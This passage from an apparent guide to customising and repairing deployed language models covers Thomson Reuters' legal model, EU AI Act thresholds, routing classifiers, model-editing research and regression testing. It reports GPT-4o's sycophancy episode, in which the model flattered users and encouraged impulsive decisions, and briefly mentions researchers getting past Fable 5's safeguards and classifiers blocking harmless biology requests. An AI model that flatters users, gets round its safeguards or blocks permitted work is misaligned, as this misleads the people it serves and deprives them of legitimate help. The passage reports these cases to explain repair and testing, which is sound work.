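| Legal work, average of ten tests | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Legal work in many steps | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Contract understanding | 68.4 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
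| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

Coding, factuality and robustness all ended below the parent's scores, though Chen, Parker and colleagues report mild forgetting only in coding. Most of the damage to robustness happened when they changed the model's values, and later training repaired much of it. The average over nine general abilities rose by 3.2 points, but by only 0.9 without the long-document test. Snowdon already had nearly all of the improvement on long documents before the legal training began. Even so, a large gain in legal work with small losses elsewhere is much better than the company's first results with LoRA.

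Thomson scored slightly lower than Snowdon on contract understanding, so the legal training seems to have added nothing there. Kimi K3, an open-weight model not specialised in law, scored 77.2, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B scored 73.2. For this skill, choosing a different parent model would have helped more than Thomson's legal training did. The training made the largest difference in long legal assignments, where Gemma scored only 34.2.

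The company also says in *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) that Thomson's research reports are more reliable than those of its competitors. The cited sources supported 83% of Thomson's claims, compared with 65% and 68% for two leading models. But Thomson searched the company's legal databases, while the others searched the open web. A frozen model with access to the same databases might have closed some of the gap.

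### What the customisation cost

The final training run for Thomson took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing. Chen, Parker and colleagues estimate the total cost of development at about $40 million, so the run was about 1% of it. The rest included staff, experiments, outside partners and legal experts. Much of that went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse, so a second model should be cheaper.

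Most firms could not copy the parts of the project that cost the most. Thomson Reuters had a team of about 30 scientists and engineers, over 3,000 legal and tax experts and several trillion tokens of its own content, of which it has used less than 10% in continued pretraining. Kardos-Nyheim describes senior lawyers working full-time for months to list what a good answer to a hard research question must contain. Two excellent lawyers often score the same answer differently, so the company also had to measure their agreement and rewrite instructions they interpreted differently. The law firm would face a smaller version of this problem if its partners' comments in the archive contradicted one another.

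Hron told Lorica that Thomson handles 5% to 10% of the model use in CoCounsel, the company's assistant for lawyers, which also runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Thomson is mainly used to review large sets of documents, such as all the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) adds that customers' administrators can switch that feature to another model. They can therefore stop using Thomson without waiting for a repair if it turns out to have forgotten something important.

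The company behind the coding tool Cursor also built on a downloaded model. It tested several candidates on coding knowledge and on Cursor's own code, chose Kimi K2.5, and trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning in an environment with tools like those in the product. According to Lorica, the company had to build much of the supporting infrastructure itself, including isolated environments where the model could run code during training. Like CoCounsel, Cursor offered its own model alongside other companies' models.

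Nobody can withdraw weights that a company has downloaded, but the customised model still becomes outdated. C3 AI has repeated its training on five generations of open models, and Kardos-Nyheim writes that Thomson's base model has changed many times. Each change requires another training run and a full set of tests, although the data and test questions can be reused. Future base models may also have less generous terms. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that Alibaba wants to charge its biggest users, and quotes Hron as saying that nothing necessarily ties his company to Qwen.

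The law firm does not need to spend close to $40 million. Thomson Reuters has released the weights of a smaller model, Thomson-1.0-Small, which scored 67.3 on contract understanding, compared with 63.7 for its parent. The firm could try it as a frozen checkpoint or fine-tune it further. But Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size, scored higher on that test, so the firm should first compare both on its own contracts.

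### Legal duties after modification

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is one of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the new provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the data added.

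Few customers will reach this threshold. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens, so Thomson's 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining would amount to a third of its parent's training only if the parent was trained on no more than 600 billion. Instella-MoE, a far smaller model, was trained on 7.1 trillion. Thomson's later stages add to its total, but probably not enough to reach the threshold.

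The firm's own project would be smaller still. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per weight for each token processed. For a model with 8 billion weights and three passes through 1.5 million tokens of annotated clauses, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 150,000 times below the lower fixed threshold. The firm would not become a provider of a general-purpose model, but the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses could still apply to its use of the assistant, even if it never changed a weight.

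## Fixing failures after deployment

Suppose the lawyers at the law firm have kept a list of the assistant's bad answers to clients. Before changing anything, they need to know why each answer was bad, because the same mistake can have several causes. If the assistant tells a tenant that the notice period is two months when the law now requires three, the new statute may have been missing from both its training data and its prompt. Or the statute may have been in the prompt and the model misapplied it, in which case a better document search won't help.

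### Matching the repair to the cause

A few quick experiments usually narrow down the cause. The lawyers can paste the relevant section of the statute into the prompt, and if the answer becomes correct, the model lacked information. If the answer stays wrong, they can reword the instruction or split the task into steps. If neither helps, the model probably lacks the skill. Asking the same question 20 times shows whether the fault is constant or occasional.

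| Cause | Example | Repair that addresses it | Repair that only hides it | Who can address the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Gives a repealed notice period | Put the new statute in the document collection | Block answers about notice periods | Any customer who controls the prompt |
| Misunderstood instruction | Told to be brief, leaves out exceptions | Reword the instruction or add an example | Send short answers back for a rewrite | Any customer |
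| Missing skill | Gets interest on late rent wrong | Add a calculator, fine-tune, or use a stronger model | Tell clients to check the figures | Any customer for tools, otherwise someone who can train or replace the model |
| Bad default behaviour | Agrees with whatever the client proposes | Preference tuning or reward training | Add "do not flatter" to the prompt | The maker, or a customer who can train the model |
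| Rare unsafe output | Once in 50,000 requests, helps to backdate a contract | Safety training | Filter the output or route the request elsewhere | The maker, or a customer who can train the model |

A repair that only hides a fault leaves the model as likely as before to make the mistake wherever the repair doesn't apply. Such a repair can still be the best choice. In 100,000 requests, the firm would see about two cases of backdating, too few to train on or to show whether training had worked. A filter might stop both. If it also blocked one good answer in every 1,000, it would hold back about 100, but those clients would only have to wait for a lawyer.

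### Repairs outside the weights

A prompt change is the quickest repair and the easiest to undo. But the prompt applies to every request, so a line added to fix one complaint can alter answers that nobody complained about. An instruction such as "Mention every exception" may improve the advice on indemnities but make every other answer longer. Updating the document collection affects only the requests where the search finds the new text. If the firm adds a new statute without removing the old one, the model may receive both.

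An output filter checks a finished answer and blocks it or passes it to a person, but it can't produce a better one. Routing sends certain requests to a different model, which can produce a better answer.

Anthropic used routing when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had concluded that people could misuse the model for cyberattacks or dangerous biological research, so it added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for such misuse and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Claude Mythos 5, offered to selected organisations, was the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch, but Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests.

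Repairing a router can also cause regressions. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a newly trained classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the repair to this separate classifier made the service worse for some programmers.

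Routing also makes a service harder to test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A firm testing a routed service should record which model wrote each answer, or it may credit one model with another's results.

### Waiting for the maker

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms or laboratory results, and customers could do little about it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* suggests editing the message and trying again, or sending feedback. Users can turn off automatic switching, but then a blocked request pauses the conversation. The classifiers read files and search results as well as messages, so a lawyer reviewing a drug-development agreement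 might trigger one without typing anything about biology.

The customers had to wait until early August for a fix. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests while letting more harmless ones through. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again in September when it released Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

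This fault was in a classifier rather than in the frozen model's weights, and Anthropic had accepted it so that it could release the model sooner. But as with a fault in the weights, only Anthropic could fix it, so customers who couldn't wait two months had to use another model for biology.

### Counting repairs and regressions

A firm that can fine-tune its model doesn't have to wait, but training may break answers that were right before. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 requests fail, and fine-tuning repairs 1,800 of them. If it also breaks 1.5% of the 98,000 requests that used to succeed, then

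net gain = 1,800 − 0.015 × 98,000 = 1,800 − 1,470 = 330

Suppose a firm's model gives 100,000 answers, of which 2,000 are failures. Fine-tuning fixes 1,800 of these failures but breaks 1.5% of the 98,000 good answers, which adds 1,470 new failures. The failure rate falls only from 2% to 1.67%, although the training fixed nine out of ten known faults. If fine-tuning broke about 1.84% of the good answers (1,800 / 98,000), the new failures would cancel out the fixes. If it broke 2%, the firm would end up with 160 more failures than it started with.

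By comparison, Harmon and colleagues called forgetting low when it affected less than 10% of benchmark questions. Benchmarks are probably harder than most of the firm's daily requests, so the two percentages aren't equivalent. But a loss that looks small in research could easily be too large for a service that already works 98% of the time. The break-even rate also falls as the model improves. If only 500 requests failed and training repaired 450, it would be 0.45%.

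The firm can reduce the risk by using the fine-tuned model only for the kind of request that causes trouble. Suppose a router sends 5,000 such requests to the fine-tuned model, including all 2,000 failures, and sends the rest to the parent model. Only 3,000 good answers are then at risk, and a break rate of 1.5% would cause 45 regressions instead of 1,470. The rate may be higher for these requests, because they resemble the training data most closely, but even a much higher rate would cause fewer than 1,470 regressions.

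Counting every failure equally can also give the wrong verdict. Suppose each of the 1,800 repaired failures was a formatting mistake that took a lawyer two minutes to correct, so the repair saves 3,600 minutes. If all 1,470 regressions are equally minor, they cost 2,940 minutes and the firm comes out ahead. Now suppose some of them are wrong court deadlines, each of which takes five hours to put right. With s such errors, the cost is

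2 × (1,470 − s) + 300 × s = 2,940 + 298s minutes

Three wrong deadlines bring the time lost to 3,834 minutes, more than the repair saves. Conversely, fine-tuning may be worthwhile even when it breaks more answers than it repairs, if the original failures were wrong deadlines and the regressions are missing bullet points.

### Editing single facts in the weights

Model editing tries to avoid this problem by changing one fact in a model's weights without changing anything else. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential method, rank-one model editing (ROME). To find where a model recalls facts, they gave it sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled its internal representation of the subject, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back "Seattle". Across 1,000 facts, certain middle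 layers mattered most as the model processed the last token of the subject's name.

As in Kaplan and colleagues' account of interference, each subject has a key, k. Multiplying k by a weight matrix W in one of these layers gives the value, a list of numbers that carries what the model knows about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the resulting keys to get k.
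2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", with a KL penalty that limits other changes to how it understands the Space Needle.
3. Change W so that k now produces v.

The last step uses the formula

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C is a table of how keys vary in ordinary text, calculated from Wikipedia. It steers the change away from directions that many other keys use. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For another subject with key q, the output changes by

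(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If the fraction is 0.05, the other subject moves 5% as far as the Space Needle did, which is probably harmless. But the total shift grows with the square root of the number of unrelated edits, as it does for new facts in fine-tuning, so a hundred edits with that fraction would move the other subject about half as far as a full edit would.

In one standard test on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, ROME succeeded for 99.8% of facts. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that such tests were too easy. Suppose an edit should teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. The usual test gave the model "Horacio" before asking for the next token, even if the model would have written another name, and cut the answer off at the correct length. When the model had to write the whole answer, the average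 success rate of six editing methods fell from about 96% to 38.5%. After 1,000 edits in a row, it was about 10%.

Repeated edits also damage general ability. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that most methods preserved Llama 2 7B's abilities for fewer than 20 edits, although one, PMET, preserved them for hundreds. After 10,000 edits, the models they tested answered any input with an empty string or random characters. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a slow loss of earlier edits and skills followed by a sudden collapse. A firm that stopped testing during the slow phase might not notice the damage until the model was useless.

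More recent methods do better, though results conflict. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues edited a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. Ten edits with ROME lowered its average accuracy on reasoning tests by 2.7 points, and 100 edits brought it close to zero. AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to the weights to directions that should not affect existing knowledge, caused almost no loss. But AlphaEdit noticeably lowered scores on coding and science questions in *FisherEdit* (October 2026), which proposes a rival method.

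*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence that collapse is avoidable. The study examined three editors that rescale each edit using running averages from all earlier edits. With these editors, Llama 3 8B largely kept its scores on five language tests through 30,000 edits, while other methods degraded it rapidly. But the tests covered short tasks such as judging sentiment or grammar, so they don't show whether the model could still do mathematics or write a long answer.

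Researchers also disagree about why collapse happens. Ren and colleagues attribute it to directions in which a model's internal signals are normally so weak that even a small edit overwhelms them. But they also measured the effect of a single edit with ROME or AlphaEdit, and it already exceeded the normal signal in more than 99% of directions in most of the layers they checked, even though one edit does little visible harm. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes collapse to damage to the strongest directions in the weight matrices. This explanation is more convincing because protecting those directions substantially preserved general abilities in tests with up to 20,000 edits.

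Even a successful edit may be too narrow. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) finds that methods do much worse on related facts than on the edited fact itself. The firm's model might learn that the notice period is three months and still calculate a tenant's leaving date from two. Ren and colleagues measured this as well, and compared editing with a simple retrieval method that leaves the weights alone. These are the percentages of correct answers on their reasoning model:

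| Method | Edited fact, one edit | Edited facts, many edits | Conclusions from the facts, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 46.0 | 7.6 |
| Retrieval | 85.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 |

Retrieval is slower than using an edited model because each request requires a document search. Editing might therefore suit a small model that runs on a laptop and needs a few corrections. When a statute changes, the law firm should update the documents its model searches rather than edit the model.

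### Going back to an earlier version

If an update causes a fault, the most reliable repair is often to undo the update. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT became sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

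The prompt change protected users while OpenAI prepared the rollback, but it only hid the fault. The new weights still favoured agreement. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

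OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good. Its standard evaluations did not measure sycophancy, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it probably had the same bias as the reward that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It has since added tests for sycophancy and decided that behaviour problems can block a launch.

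A rollback restores the old model's faults as well as its strengths. OpenAI had also intended its update to improve the use of memory and fresher data, and users presumably lost those improvements. A customer can roll back only if the earlier version survives as a saved checkpoint or as a snapshot that the host has not retired.

Replacing the model with a different one is the most far-reaching fix. The new model may have a skill that no prompt could give the old one, but switching can also change any answer the firm has already checked. Before switching, the firm could send copies of real requests to the new model for a few weeks, without showing clients its answers, and compare them with the old model's.

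### What a regression test must contain

A regression test runs the old and new versions on the same cases and looks for answers that have become worse. The firm's test should include:

- the failures it wanted to repair, with reworded versions that it kept out of the training data
- a random sample of real requests that the old version handled correctly
- cases close to the repair where the answer should stay the same, such as commercial leases if only the residential notice period has changed
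- serious mistakes such as wrong deadlines, however rare they are in practice
- abilities outside the main task, including Spanish and arithmetic, and both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming
- long conversations and open questions, which a person reads for tone.

Before it sees the test results, the firm should decide how serious each kind of mistake is and which ones would block a release. It also has to test the complete system with the prompt, documents and filters that clients will use. The GPT-4o case shows why it should test all the changes together, even if each has passed on its own. If an experienced lawyer finds the new answers odd but can't say why, the firm should investigate before releasing the update.

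The random sample has to be large. If 15 of 1,000 previously correct answers become wrong, the break rate could plausibly be from 0.9% to 2.5%, so the firm couldn't tell whether the rate was above the break-even rate of 1.84%. If 150 of 10,000 become wrong, the range narrows to about 1.3% to 1.8%. Even that sample would probably miss an error that occurs three times in 98,000 requests, so the firm also has to write test cases specifically for serious mistakes.

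Some apparent regressions are due to chance, because a model that samples its answers may get a question right once and wrong the next time. Running the old version twice shows how often this happens. If 1% of its correct answers turn wrong on the second run and 1.5% turn wrong after fine-tuning, the 1.5% figure overstates the damage from fine-tuning.

### Known faults and repeated tests

A frozen model keeps its faults, but the firm's test results for it stay useful. If the lawyers know that it miscalculates interest, they can check every interest figure, and they don't need to test its Spanish again after each complaint. This holds only while the rest of the system stays the same. The firm needs to run new tests after adding or changing a prompt or filter, even though the weights haven't changed, and Fable 5's customers saw the service change when Anthropic retrained a classifier. A change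 in the law can also make a correct test answer wrong.

The firm may be able to fix a model's faults one by one through retraining, but each round makes earlier test results less reliable. Suppose a full regression test takes three lawyers two days. Retraining every month would require 72 lawyer-days of testing a year, while collecting the failures and retraining four times a year would require 24. Between rounds, the firm could handle urgent failures with prompts, document updates and filters, and test those changes on the requests they affect and on the most serious cases.
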